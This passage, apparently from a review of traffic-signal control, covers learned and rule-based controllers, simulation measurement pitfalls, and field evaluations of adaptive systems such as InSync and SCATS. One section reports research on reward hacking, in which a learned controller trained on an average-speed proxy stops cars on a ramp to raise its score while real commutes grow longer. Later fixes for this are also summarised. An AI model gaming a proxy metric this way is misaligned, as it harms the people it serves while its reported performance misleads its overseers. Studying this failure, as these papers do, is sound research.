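| Synthetic grid | 25 | 550 | 274 | 259 | 204 |
| Manhattan | 2,668 | 1,845 | 1,441 | 1,293 | 862 |

In Cologne, with eight junctions, the wider view did no better than independent agents. In Manhattan, it cut trip times by a third. Ingolstadt is the most interesting case for displaced costs, because trips there took 19% longer under independent agents than under the timed plan, and 17% longer under max-pressure control. This could be expected if each junction cleared its own queue into the next one, but Zhu and colleagues give no results by junction, so the agents may instead have learned poor timings. Another method, whose agents pooled their training data, did even worse in Ingolstadt, at 454 seconds per trip.

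The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since HALO also differs from the methods it was compared with in its inputs and neural network. The researchers also tested HALO with parts removed one at a time. Removing the attention to neighbouring junctions lowered the reward slightly, removing the broadcast summary or the targets lowered it more, and removing the whole network-level program lowered it most. These results support the wider view, although they measure reward during training and not seconds per trip.

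A junction may be able to avoid harming its neighbours without information about the whole city. In *Slower but Faster*, Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026) compared several kinds of junction on a regular grid of 16 and on an irregular version with diagonal streets. Each run covered four hours. Base demand was 1,472 vehicles an hour, which they also doubled and tripled. In some runs they added a surge in every second ten-minute period.

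Two of their controllers follow simple rules and do not learn. AcoLight keeps a phase green until its queue has cleared, its time is up, or the road ahead is blocked. It gives the next green first to any queue that has reached the junction behind it, which directly counters spillback. Analytic+ scores each movement by the number of cars it could serve divided by the time that would take, including switching time. For example, twelve cars that need 20 seconds of green after 10 seconds of switching score 0.4 cars a second. They have to wait while the movement already on green can clear another five cars in 10 seconds, which scores 0.5. A second rule overrides the score when a queue becomes too long.

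Mean delay on the irregular network at triple demand stayed below 90 seconds under both rules, even with surges. It reached 611 seconds under the timed plan, and a quarter of the vehicles never finished their trips. Neither rule optimizes a network-wide total.

Dailisan and colleagues also replaced the signals with roundabouts, where each driver reacts only to gaps in the circulating traffic. Up to twice the base demand, roundabouts produced the lowest delay on both networks. At triple demand with the strongest surges, the irregular network locked up, and 7,444 vehicles completed their trips per run, compared with 18,530 under Analytic+. The same rule had worked well at lower demand, but it could not clear full roundabouts that were blocking one another.

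The choice of junctions to convert also mattered. With triple but steady demand on the irregular network, the researchers converted eight junctions and left the others with signals that extend a green while cars keep arriving. Delay fell by 15% when they picked the eight junctions that lie on the most shortest paths. When they picked the eight with the heaviest traffic, it rose by 4% on average, though results varied between runs. With surges, converting the busiest eight was 25–50% worse than converting none. The two sets had six junctions in common.

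### A proxy that stopped cars from merging

A reward can take every car into account and still omit a cost, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They simulated a motorway that cars join from a ramp. Their learned controller drives some of the cars and does not control any signals. It sets the acceleration of each car it drives based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind. A standard model of human driving controls the other cars.

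The true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. In training, the researchers replaced commute time with the cars' average speed, because faster traffic usually means shorter trips. Controllers with small neural networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so motorway traffic didn't have to slow down to let them in. This raised both average speed and average commute time.

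A hypothetical example shows how average speed and average commute time can both rise. Suppose there are 38 cars on the motorway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 40 travel at 20 metres a second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If the two stop, the other 38 travel at 24 metres a second and take 42 seconds. The average speed of all 40 cars rises from 20 to 22.8 metres a second. But after ten minutes, the two on the ramp have each waited 600 seconds, which brings the average time per car to about 70 seconds and rising. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing.

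As the researchers enlarged the neural network, the controller switched abruptly from merging to blocking at a certain size, and true performance dropped sharply, with little warning at smaller sizes. The networks were tiny (the one they chose as a trusted example for this task had a single hidden layer of four units), so the result doesn't show at what size a present-day controller would do the same. True performance also fell when they let the controller choose accelerations more finely, though its proxy score barely changed.

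Pan and colleagues tested three other proxies on traffic tasks. One, which rewarded speed only near the merge, is very close to a local metric. True performance again fell abruptly. Another proxy, which penalized lane changes too lightly, had the same effect, while one that penalized acceleration too lightly did no harm. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of the trusted controller. On the average-speed task, the best of three detectors rated a problematic controller as more suspicious than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

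Later researchers have largely fixed the merging task, with help from information that the proxy does not contain. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started from a base policy that imitates human drivers. Under ordinary driving, average speed and commute time do go together. The link breaks only in situations that human drivers hardly ever create, such as a car parked indefinitely on a ramp. The researchers therefore trained the controller to maximize

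$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde R)$ is the proxy reward that policy $\pi$ earns, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mu$ describes how often a policy gets into each situation. The $\chi^2$ term grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. If human-like driving has cars stopped on the ramp 0.1% of the time and the new policy doubles that, $\chi^2$ is about 0.001. If the new policy raises it to 10%, $\chi^2$ is nearly 10.

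True reward in this task is negative, so scores closer to zero are better. In thousands, the human-like policy scored −2.28, and the controller trained on the proxy alone scored −57.38, about 25 times worse. The controller trained with the penalty scored −1.15, and one trained on the true reward scored −0.93. Training with the penalty therefore achieved over four-fifths of the possible improvement on human-like driving. The penalty result is a best case because the researchers reported the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, and a designer who has only the proxy cannot measure the true reward.

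Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that controllers trained with this penalty still reached some situations the base policy never visited, because the program that estimates the penalty had received too little training to detect them. More training reduced the problem. Their own method prepares the controller for the worst true reward that is still consistent with the proxy under ordinary driving. It gave higher worst-case scores, but those scores exclude runs that entered situations the base policy never visited. The researchers reported separately how common those situations were.

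Another approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) collected judgements on pairs of runs, one from the proxy-trained controller and one from a reference policy, and used them to lower the reward for behaviour that had gone wrong. On the traffic task, the repaired reward produced better driving than the reference policy, but its advantage over some other methods was not statistically significant. The judgements came from a program that used the true reward, so they always took account of the cars on the ramp, whereas a person watching only the motorway would have preferred the wrong run.

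### Who waits in Zürich

The controller in the merging task held cars back because the reward was wrong, whereas perimeter control holds them back to lower the total. Researchers can use a simulator to check whether the total falls. The network that Rimoldi and colleagues simulated has almost 15,000 roads and about 7,000 junctions. They used the city's detectors to estimate demand from 16:00 to 21:00 on a day of average congestion, with more than 170,000 vehicles.

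The controller adjusts the same 47 signals the city uses to regulate traffic. It uses recorded data to predict how their green times will affect traffic density in each district. Every 72 seconds, it chooses timings that should bring each district close to the density at which it carries the most traffic. The experiments compared the controller with SUMO's static plan and an earlier perimeter controller that relies on an explicit traffic model.

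| | Static plan | Model-based controller | Data-driven controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time (min) | 45.2 | 38.5 | 37.1 |
| Mean waiting time (min) | 28.3 | 23.1 | 21.9 |
| Trips completed | 176,821 | 176,980 | 178,035 |

Multiplying mean travel time by completed trips gives about 133,000 vehicle-hours under the static plan and 110,000 under the data-driven controller, a saving of roughly 23,000 in one evening. Three-quarters of the reduction in mean travel time remained when the controller changed the timings only every six cycles, or about seven minutes.

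The researchers looked for patterns in the controller's signal timings and found one that accounted for nearly half of the variation. In this pattern, the controller gave extra green time to signals at the main access points, such as motorway exits, for about two and a half hours. As density approached the critical level, it shifted green time from these signals to those around the centre. Drivers arriving from the motorway then waited longer, which gave traffic already inside time to clear.

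Rimoldi and colleagues report a mean reduction of eight minutes in travel time, but they do not break the figure down by origin. The arriving drivers may have made up for their wait with a faster trip across the centre, or their trips may have become longer overall so that everyone else's could be shorter.

Some of the drivers who waited may not have been heading for the centre. For each junction, the controller sets only the share of the cycle in which any approach has green. To hold back traffic from a motorway exit, it lengthens the period when every approach has red, so drivers on a crossing street wait too. The researchers accept this to keep the computation fast, and note that controlling each phase separately would be possible but would take more computation.

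### Cars that have not entered yet

Holding traffic at the edge of a simulated network can also cause a counting error. When an entry road is full, the next car waits outside the map until there is room. SUMO starts measuring a car's travel time when the car enters. Unless the researcher adds the time spent waiting outside, a controller can lower the average travel time by keeping cars off the map.

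Suppose 1,200 cars are due to enter a small network at an even rate over one hour. If all of them enter on time, each takes 10 minutes to cross. A new controller admits only 900 an hour, and with less traffic inside, each crossing takes 7 minutes. A queue outside grows to 300 cars by the end of the hour and takes another 20 minutes to clear. The first car waits one second and each later car waits one second longer than the one before it, so the last waits 20 minutes and the mean wait outside is 10 minutes.

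| What the average includes | All admitted on time (min) | Entry restricted (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside the network, all cars | 10 | 7 |
| Time since planned departure, only trips finished within the hour | 10 | 13.6 |
| Time since planned departure, all cars | 10 | 17 |

The controller reduces travel time by 30% under the first measure but increases it by 70% under the last. The middle row includes the entry queue but stops measuring after an hour, which leaves out the cars with the longest waits.

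Published studies differ on this point, even when they use similar networks. Dailisan and colleagues include the wait to enter the network in each vehicle's delay, but average only over completed trips, as in the middle row. For the tests that converted some of the junctions, they use a second measure, which averages the time lost per vehicle on each road. It omits the entry queue and the time lost on the roundabouts, caps the loss at five minutes, and weights quiet and busy roads equally.

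The choice of measure changes the size of the result. On the irregular network at triple demand with the largest surges, the second measure gives 164 seconds for a network of roundabouts and 97 for Analytic+, a ratio of 1.7. The first measure gives several hundred seconds per vehicle for the roundabouts and fewer than 90 for Analytic+. The two measures differ in more than the entry queue, so the queue can't account for the whole gap.

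Zhu and colleagues define travel time as the time from entering the network to leaving it, which excludes the entry queue. They define delay as travel time minus the time the trip would take without hold-ups, so delay should always be less than travel time. Yet on the synthetic arterial, every method has a mean delay well above its mean travel time. HALO, for example, has a mean delay of 683 seconds and a mean travel time of 341 seconds. This could happen if the delay figures included the wait to enter the network, but the paper does not explain it.

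In Zürich, the number of completed trips rose slightly, so the controller did not shorten the average by leaving more trips unfinished. The results do not include a separate figure for time spent waiting to enter. Rimoldi and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a grid of 64 junctions, where the static plan ended in gridlock. Mean travel time fell from 27.5 minutes under the static plan to 24.9 under the new controller. These averages probably understate the improvement because they count only completed trips, and the static plan left 1,513 of 6,149 vehicles stranded, compared with 507 under the new controller.

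SUMO can also hide delay inside the network. When a car has been stuck for too long, the program can move it past the jam to a point further along its route, which researchers call teleporting. This happened to about 1,350 vehicles per run in the gridlocked roundabout network, compared with 263 with signals that extend their greens. The simulated jam was therefore milder than a real one would have been.

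### What the simulations assume

Dailisan and colleagues fixed every driver's route so that they could test all their methods on the same traffic. This made the comparison clean, but no driver could avoid a jammed roundabout or crowd onto a road that had become faster. In the Zürich simulation, cars regularly recalculated their routes from current conditions, but the list of trips was the same under every controller, so nobody left home earlier, took a tram, or made an extra journey because the roads were clearer. The controller also received the demand estimate as an input, whereas a real one would have to forecast it.

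Simulated detectors are better than real ones. HALO's agents receive the queue length, the occupancy and the first car's waiting time for every incoming lane directly from the simulator. Zhu and colleagues list sensor failures, lost data and late messages as problems for future work. Such faults might affect a controller like HALO, which relies on a city-wide summary, more than they affect one that uses only its own detectors, and this would narrow HALO's lead.

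The measured gain also depends on the baseline. The 18% reduction in travel time in the Zürich simulation is relative to a static plan from the simulator's configuration. According to Dailisan and colleagues, the real city already uses perimeter control at the edge of its inner city. Compared with the model-based perimeter controller, the reduction was only 4%. Dailisan and colleagues likewise took their timed plan from SUMO's defaults, and a plan tuned by an engineer to the same traffic would have been harder to beat.

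None of these experiments includes SCOOT, SCATS or InSync, the systems that cities buy. Their software is proprietary, so without the vendor's cooperation an outside researcher can test only an imitation based on published descriptions. An imitation may differ from the product in details that determine who waits, such as the limits on how much green time a side street can lose.

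## Corridor studies before and after installation

Most evidence on the adaptive systems that cities buy comes from test drives along single roads before and after installation. The more careful studies also measure delay on some side streets.

### Route 291 in Lee's Summit

In spring 2009 the Missouri Department of Transportation installed InSync at 12 signals along 2.5 miles of Route 291 in Lee's Summit, near Kansas City. The old signals already used cameras to detect waiting cars, and the department's engineers had retimed them fairly often, but the road still jammed at peak hours. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Traffic Signal System* (Hutton, Bokenkroger and Meyer, 2010) compared traffic in November 2008 with traffic one month and five months after installation.

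Test drivers drove the length of the road with a GPS receiver on three weekdays in each round. They passed about as many cars as passed them so that their times would be typical. They completed 10 to 13 runs in each direction for each of five times of day. The two later rounds gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them. The table gives mean travel times in seconds.

| Time of day | Northbound before | Northbound after | Southbound before | Southbound after |
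|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning peak | 246 | 250 | 343 | 233 |
| Mid-morning | 247 | 234 | 370 | 226 |
| Noon | 306 | 251 | 392 | 245 |
| Evening peak | 292 | 248 | 344 | 270 |
| Night | 244 | 210 | 251 | 232 |

Mid-morning southbound trips took 39% less time, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) put that figure in the headline of its database entry on the project. Northbound trips did not get faster in the morning peak, and their 13-second gain in mid-morning could be due to chance. The old timings had favoured northbound traffic in the morning, while southbound drivers stopped about four times. InSync removed nearly all these stops. Some of the southbound gain may therefore have come from better offsets, which need not take green time from side streets.

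At four of the 12 junctions, observers counted the cars queueing on each side approach every 16 seconds for 20 minutes, in the morning peak, mid-morning and the evening peak. Each car in a count represents about 16 seconds of waiting, so multiplying the sum of the counts by 16 gives the approximate total delay in seconds. Dividing that by the number of arrivals gives the average delay per vehicle, which rose on most approaches, usually by no more than 12 seconds.

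### The break-even flow

A junction loses time overall only if its side-street drivers are numerous enough to outweigh the saving on the main street:

$$\frac{q_{\text{side}}}{q_{\text{main}}} > \frac{\text{time saved per main-street driver}}{\text{time lost per side-street driver}}$$

At Chipman Road in the morning peak, average delay on the two side-street approaches rose by about 7 seconds, while southbound drivers going straight saved 17 seconds. The side street would need to carry about 2.5 times the southbound flow for its added delay to cancel that saving.

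Hutton and colleagues published the counts needed to work this out, but did not do the calculation. On a Thursday in August 2009, observers recorded every movement at Chipman Road for 12 hours. The sum below combines their counts for 7:30 to 8:30 a.m. with the measured changes in delay.

| Movement | Vehicles in the hour | Change in delay (s) | Change in total (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southbound, straight on | 587 | −17.1 | −2.8 |
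| Northbound, straight on | 802 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Eastbound side approach | 134 | +6.7 | +0.2 |
| Westbound side approach | 91 | +7.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | 1,614 | | −1.8 |

The side street carried 225 vehicles, far fewer than the roughly 1,450 needed to cancel the southbound gain. The northbound estimate is the least certain. With only three dozen test runs, the true change could be anywhere from about 9 seconds less to 14 seconds more. At the upper end, northbound drivers would lose 3.1 vehicle-hours, more than southbound drivers gained. The uncertainty about the main street is larger than the total estimated loss on the side street.

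The sum also omits drivers who turned off the main road, because the test cars always went straight. In that hour, 163 vehicles turned left from Route 291 onto Chipman Road, and nobody timed them. An extra delay of about 40 seconds for each of them would have cancelled the remaining gain.

In the evening peak, average waits at Chipman Road increased for all four measured movements, by 10 seconds for southbound drivers going straight on and by less than 3 seconds for the other three. A southbound trip along the whole road still took 74 seconds less, largely because the wait at Langsford Road fell from 51 seconds to 6. Measurements at a single junction are therefore not enough to evaluate a coordinated road.

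Langsford Road also had the largest side-street loss of the study. In the evening peak, average delay on its westbound approach rose from 22.8 seconds to 40.7, the mean of the two rounds after installation (46.3 and 35.0). Observers counted 171 and 207 vehicles there in 20 minutes, or about 570 an hour, so the added delay was about 2.8 vehicle-hours per hour. On the main road, drivers going straight on saved 19 seconds northbound and 45 southbound. Nearby counts suggest 1,000 and 1,200 vehicles an hour in the two directions. If only half of them went straight on at Langsford Road, they would still have saved about 10 vehicle-hours per hour.

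### Whether the gain "more than offset" the loss

Hutton and colleagues write in their summary that the reduction in main-street delay "more than offset" the increase on side streets, but in the body of their report they write only that average delay to all drivers "most likely decreased". The second wording fits their evidence better. Each side-street figure is a single data point, so they could not test whether a change was larger than ordinary variation. They measured side streets at only four junctions and did not add up delay for the whole road.

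A rough calculation for the morning peak suggests that drivers on the main street saved more time than those on the side streets lost. Counts at three points on Route 291 suggest that traffic averaged about 590 vehicles an hour southbound and 850 northbound. If drivers who used only part of the road saved time in proportion to the distance they drove, main-street drivers saved about 17 vehicle-hours in each hour of the peak. Side-street drivers at the four measured junctions lost a total of 2.3 vehicle-hours, nearly all of it at Tudor Road and Chipman Road. If the average loss was the same at the other eight junctions, the total loss would be nearly 7 vehicle-hours, leaving a net saving of about 10. To cancel the saving, losses at those eight junctions would have to average 1.8 vehicle-hours, almost as much as at Tudor Road, which had the busiest side approaches on the corridor.

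Between the two periods, traffic fell 14% northbound and rose 9% southbound, which complicates the comparison. The researchers report that total volume was "within 4 percent" and take this to mean that changes in traffic do not explain the results, but the total combines these opposite changes. The southbound gain looks stronger than it does in the raw figures because it came despite heavier traffic. The northbound gain looks weaker because traffic was lighter, particularly in the evening peak, when one counter near the southern end registered 36% fewer axles than before installation. That counter may have been faulty, because neighbouring ones recorded no such fall. The team had already discarded the counts from the first round after installation because some sensors had come off the road.

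Side-street counts in the morning peak also changed. They rose by about 30% and 50% on the two Tudor Road approaches and fell by half on the westbound Columbus Street approach. Delay rose at Tudor Road and fell sharply on that Columbus Street approach. Drivers may have switched streets, or observers may have counted during an unusual 20 minutes, so the signals are not the only possible cause of the changes in delay.

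The study may also have missed added delay just outside the measured road. It timed test drivers from the middle of the first junction to the middle of the last, so the times exclude the queue at the signal where traffic enters. Southbound, that signal is at Mulberry Street, and Hutton and colleagues describe it as a meter that gathers cars into groups before releasing them into the green wave. Delay just past the signal rose by 17 seconds in the evening peak, but the study gives no figure for the wait before it. A simulation that ignores cars waiting to enter the map has the same gap.

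### Thirteen corridors in Virginia

The Virginia Department of Transportation began installing InSync on 13 roads in 2011. *Evaluation of the Virginia Department of Transportation Adaptive Signal Control Technology Pilot* (Fontaine, Ma and Hu, 2015) applied much the same method to all of them, with six hours of test drives on one day before the change and one day after. On the same days, observers measured side-street delay at two to four junctions per road. On some roads the researchers also had several weeks of travel times from Bluetooth readers, which recognise a passing phone or car radio at one point and again at the next.

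The test drives showed significantly shorter travel times in 51 of 78 comparisons (13 roads, two directions, three times of day) and significantly longer ones in seven. Side-street delay rose in 78 of the 111 cases in which observers could measure it. On average, this delay increased by 4.7 seconds per vehicle.

The table shows the results by road. Travel times come from the test drives and combine both directions. The side-street column gives the average change in seconds at each measured junction. The money columns give the researchers' estimates of the yearly value of time saved, in millions of dollars, with losses as negative numbers.

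| Road | Signals | Main-street travel time | Side-street delay (s) | Main-street value | Side-street value, all junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 29, Fauquier | 6 | −1.7% | +4.9, +5.3, −1.3 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Braddock Road, Fairfax | 5 | −1.8% | queues too long to time | −1.46 | no estimate |
| US 11, Frederick | 6 | +11.7% | +7.7, +4.5, −18.5 | −0.92 | −0.07 |
| US 250, Charlottesville | 8 | −30.5% | −2.2, +7.0 | 8.60 | −0.05 |
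| US 17/50/522, Winchester | 5 | −1.4% | −1.6, +3.6, +3.1 | 1.18 | −0.03 |
| Route 277, Frederick | 7 | −15.8% | +14.3, +1.1, +9.5, −4.4 | 2.42 | −0.11 |
| Route 7, Winchester | 12 | −14.4% | +13.0, −11.4, +3.8, +8.6 | 4.31 | −0.22 |
| US 17, York | 19 | −2% | +28.6, +13.6, −3.0, +24.4 | 9.75 | −2.03 |
| US 250, Staunton | 10 | −18.7% | +5.2, +6.3, +3.5 | 3.16 | −0.26 |
| US 50, Winchester | 8 | −9.0% | −3.0, +0.7, +4.7 | 0.59 | −0.03 |
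| Route 419, Roanoke | 9 | −13.0% | +20.7, +4.8, +8.6 | 2.14 | −0.40 |
| US 29, Lynchburg | 11 | −19.5% | +10.3, −33.3, +0.4 | 9.28 | +0.90 |
| Route 171, York | 5 | −27% | +13.9, +23.2 | 3.87 | −1.24 |

#### Where the main street gained

Fontaine and colleagues conclude that the main street generally gains when the road is not over capacity, groups of cars can stay together between signals, and traffic does not already flow well. They based this on the roads that did badly. They also tested whether the change in speed was correlated with traffic volume, signal spacing or the number of driveways, and found no correlation.

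Braddock Road was over capacity in both the morning and evening peaks, with a busy crossing road at one end and university traffic cutting across the evening flow. Moving green time from one overloaded approach to another could not help. The agency removed the system after about seven months.

On US 29 in Fauquier County, the signals were more than a mile and a half apart on average, so cars released together had spread out by the next signal. Traffic already averaged 47 to 52 miles an hour before installation, on a road with limits between 45 and 55, so there was little travel time to save.

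Traffic on US 11 slowed partly because engineers chose to give the green wave to drivers turning left off a motorway ramp, which interrupted traffic going straight. Heavy lorries made this worse because they accelerated too slowly to stay within the wave. The researchers estimate the loss on the main street at $0.92 million a year. This figure does not include any time that drivers from the ramp saved after the turn, because the test cars drove from one end of the corridor to the other.

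#### How the side-street losses enter the total

Over all 13 roads, the estimated side-street loss is about 8% of the main-street gain. Fontaine and colleagues reached this figure by assuming that the two to four junctions they measured on a road were typical of the rest of it. They call this assumption "obviously imprecise". On US 17 in York County, for example, they measured a loss of $427,000 a year at four junctions and multiplied it by 19/4 to cover all 19 signals.

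Scaling up from the measured junctions probably overstates the loss on most roads, because the researchers chose junctions with heavy side-street traffic and poor service. But it can also exaggerate a gain. In Lynchburg, delay rose at two of the three measured junctions and fell by 33 seconds at the third, Old Wards Road. The three together saved $245,000 a year, and scaling up to 11 signals raised this to $899,000. Nearly three-quarters of the estimated side-street saving comes from the eight unmeasured junctions.

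The hours covered bias the results in the other direction. On the six roads with reliable Bluetooth data, the researchers counted main-street changes around the clock, every day. They counted side-street changes only during the six hours each weekday when observers were present, and assumed no change at other times. On US 17 in York County, the side-street loss would have to be almost five times the estimate to cancel the main-street gain. If the same hourly loss continued for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, the total loss would be 2.8 times the estimate, and the net benefit would be about $4 million a year instead of nearly $8 million.

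Most roads still show an overall gain after these corrections. On Route 171, side streets lost about a third of what the main street gained, one of the larger relative losses. On US 29 in Fauquier County, doubling the side-street loss would leave no overall gain.

### San Ramon, Greeley and Florida

Fontaine and colleagues also review an evaluation by the consultancy DKS Associates of two roads in San Ramon, California, where the city installed InSync in 2010. The best result was on Bollinger Canyon Road, where westbound travel time in the evening peak halved, saving 73 seconds. At the two junctions where the consultants measured side streets, average delay rose by about 3 seconds per vehicle. They judged that the main-street gain outweighed this small increase. On the approach that gained most, drivers saved 61 seconds, so it would take about 20 times as many side-street drivers to cancel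 that saving.

The same argument does not work for eastbound traffic in the evening peak, which slowed on both roads. The consultants suggested that heavier traffic caused this. That is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether eastbound drivers would have been better or worse off under the old signals with the same traffic.

Greeley, Colorado, is the only one of these cases with a net figure in vehicle-hours. The city and the state installed InSync at 11 signals on four miles of 10th Street in early 2012. In *Adaptive Signal Timing Comparison Between the InSync and QuicTrac Adaptive Signal Systems*, Sprague (2012) says one aim of such projects is to improve traffic on the main road without simply shifting delay to side streets. Travel time along the road fell by 9% on weekdays, but delay rose on some side approaches. After subtracting this added delay, the evaluators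 estimated a net saving of 166 vehicle-hours a day, or about 23 seconds for each of the 26,500 vehicles that use the middle section of the road daily.

According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, *Adaptive signal control systems installed on two corridors in Colorado*, the evaluators measured travel times with test cars but used simulation software to estimate changes in delay. The estimate of 166 vehicle-hours therefore covers more movements than a travel-time study would, but its accuracy depends on how well the model represented those movements.

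Changes in traffic can substantially distort a before-and-after comparison. On US 24 in Woodland Park, a second road in the Colorado project, weekend travel time fell by 19% after a different system called QuicTrac was installed. Weekend traffic had also fallen by 30% between the two measurements, so much of the improvement might have happened under the old signals.

Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues (2019), in *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida*, studied eight roads with InSync or SynchroGreen adaptive signals and measured queues at two critical junctions on each. Travel time along the roads fell by 9.4% on average. Queues became 15.6% shorter on the main streets and 17.0% longer on the side streets, although the number of vehicles getting through from the side streets hardly changed.

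Queues can be converted into delay, because an average queue of ten cars adds ten vehicle-hours of delay every hour. If the two percentages applied to all the queues together, total delay would fall as long as main-street queues had been at least 9% longer in total than side-street queues. That seems likely on roads carrying 29,000 to 52,000 vehicles a day. But the averages alone don't show that total delay fell, because an average of percentages gives a queue of three cars the same weight as a queue of thirty.

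Half the Florida roads became faster in only one direction. Traffic got worse on Newberry Road in Gainesville, which had more than eight signals per mile, and the system was removed. In a regression across the eight roads, Elefteriadou and colleagues found larger improvements on roads with less traffic, fewer junctions per mile and lower initial speeds. The speed result agrees with Virginia's experience on US 29 in Fauquier County, but the junction result does not fit that road, where widely spaced signals seemed to be part of the problem. Samples of eight and 13 roads are too small to settle the matter.

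### What a before-and-after study can miss

This design is good at detecting a large change on the road where the test cars drive. The southbound saving of 110 seconds in the Lee's Summit morning peak is ten times its standard error, and it appeared one month and five months after installation. Slow growth in traffic or an unusual morning would not produce this saving.

Smaller changes are harder to measure, and in Virginia one day of test drives sometimes showed a change in the wrong direction. On Braddock Road, the drives suggested that evening trips took 10% less time, but three weeks of Bluetooth data with the system running showed slower westbound traffic at midday and in the evening. On US 17 in York County, northbound evening traffic was slower in the test drives but 4.5 miles an hour faster in the Bluetooth data. Fontaine and colleagues trusted the Bluetooth data in both cases because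 it covered far more vehicles and days. No such check was available for the side streets, where every figure comes from one day before installation and one day after.

Neither the Missouri nor the Virginia team timed traffic on a similar road whose signals stayed the same. Without that comparison, the effects of anything else that changed between the two rounds, such as the season, nearby roadworks or a new shop, are counted as effects of the system. The Virginia researchers did count vehicles at the measured junctions and found an average increase of 2.4%. They argue that this makes their estimates cautious, because more traffic should mean more delay.

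That argument holds if the extra vehicles would have been there anyway. If drivers had moved to the main road because it was faster, the roads they left would be quieter, and the study would miss that benefit. If drivers had instead started using a residential street to avoid a longer red light at a side approach, the observers would see a shorter queue at that approach and miss the added traffic on the residential street. A count at the junction cannot distinguish these cases, and the studies did not include parallel roads.

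The corridor studies also did not track traffic beyond the last signal. A green wave delivers cars in dense groups, and the next junction may not have room for them. In Lee's Summit, the signals on Route 291 end at a motorway interchange, where southbound delay in the evening peak rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. It is unknown whether queues grew on the ramps or on the road beyond them.

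### Choosing who waits

If a city's total delay falls, there is a reasonable case for accepting longer waits for some side-street drivers. The main road usually carries more people, and any signal plan has to favour somebody. Most of the losses are also small. Traffic engineers in Virginia observed that cars on side streets waited longer for a green light, but that the light usually stayed green long enough to clear the whole queue.

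Many side-street drivers also turn onto the main street. Of the 225 vehicles that arrived on Chipman Road in the morning hour, 153 turned onto Route 291. Those heading south lost about 7 seconds at the signal, but they could save up to 47 seconds in total at the junctions ahead if they stayed on Route 291 to the end and caught the green wave. The clearest losers were the 72 who drove straight across, because they lost the 7 seconds without saving any time later.

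But an average increase of 5 or 10 seconds can include much larger increases at individual junctions. At Denbigh Boulevard on US 17 in York County, side-street drivers in the evening peak waited 53 seconds longer than before, even though the road as a whole made one of the largest gains in the Virginia pilot. A resident who crosses there every evening could fairly object that nobody had decided to add this delay.

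The losses also don't look like the result of carefully weighing one group's time against another's. If the system had done that, the busiest side approaches should generally have lost the least, because each extra second there delays more vehicles. Hutton and colleagues plotted the change in delay against the number of vehicles and found no relationship. This is weak evidence, since a busy approach may also have the least green time to spare. But it is what one would expect from software that schedules the main-street green wave first and serves other traffic in the remaining time.

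Hutton and colleagues leave the department's traffic engineers to decide how much worse off a main-street gain may make any one group, and expect the decision to depend partly on what local drivers will tolerate. Engineers can decide before installation by setting a maximum average wait for each approach, even if the limit reduces the gain on the main street. If they leave the tradeoff to the optimizer, they may learn the result only from drivers' complaints or from an observer who happens to count cars at the right junction.

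## Field trials that switch the system on and off

A before-and-after study attributes every change between its two rounds to the new signals. In an on/off trial, engineers run the adaptive system on some days and the timed plan on others, so much less has time to change. Suppose that delay is also drifting for other reasons, at a steady rate $g$. The measured effect is then

$$\hat\tau = \tau + g\,(\bar t_{\text{on}} - \bar t_{\text{off}})$$

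where $\tau$ is the true effect and the other two terms are the average dates of the on days and the off days. If growing traffic adds one second to average delay every month, a study with six months between its rounds makes the new system look six seconds worse than it is. When on and off days alternate, their average dates nearly coincide and the error almost disappears.

Repetition also helps, because one unusual morning has little influence on an average over twenty days in each mode. In Virginia, a single day of test drives sometimes showed a change in the wrong direction. FHWA recommends on/off testing as best practice wherever practicable, provided each day of the week appears about equally often in both modes.

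Few cities do this. FHWA's researchers report considerable political resistance, because switching off an expensive new system looks like making traffic worse on purpose.

Alternation also has two weaknesses. First, the trial cannot detect traffic that a faster road would attract over a year, because drivers who do not know which system will run tomorrow have little reason to change their route or departure time. The same uncertainty keeps traffic comparable between on and off days. Second, effects can carry over from one period to the next. Software may need time to settle after engineers switch it on, and drivers may keep to routes they learned under the other system. Either would make on and off days more alike than they would be if each system ran permanently.

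Of the four cities below that tested adaptive signals by switching them on and off, only Mesa switched repeatedly. Champaign and Jacksonville each compared one period on with one period off, and Omaha made two such comparisons. The trials in these three cities amount to short before-and-after studies, though only days or weeks separate their rounds of measurement.

### Mesa: little change on average

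Mesa, Arizona, had been running SCATS for more than a year around the junction of Power Road and Southern Avenue when FHWA tested the system there in 2012. The city switched it on and off for randomized periods between September and December. FHWA's abstract gives about 30 days off, but the researchers' tally by day of the week adds up to 45 days off and 56 on. On four of the on days, a hardware fault left the junctions running without coordination.

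Test drivers timed eight routes of two to five minutes each, driving each route between 17 and 30 times under SCATS and between 17 and 30 times under the timed plan. Under SCATS, the average trip took 2 to 16 seconds longer on seven routes and 20 seconds less on the eighth. The researchers considered only three of these differences worth noting, two favouring the timed plan and one favouring SCATS. They also found negligible differences in the average travel times measured by Bluetooth readers.

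These comparisons made little use of the random schedule. The test drives took place on the same four weekdays in two consecutive weeks. The table of Bluetooth results compares 12 days under SCATS with the next six days under the timed plan. Those six days ended the day before Thanksgiving and did not include a Thursday. The travel times in that table are identical to those from the test drives, apparently by mistake, so the size of the Bluetooth differences is unknown.

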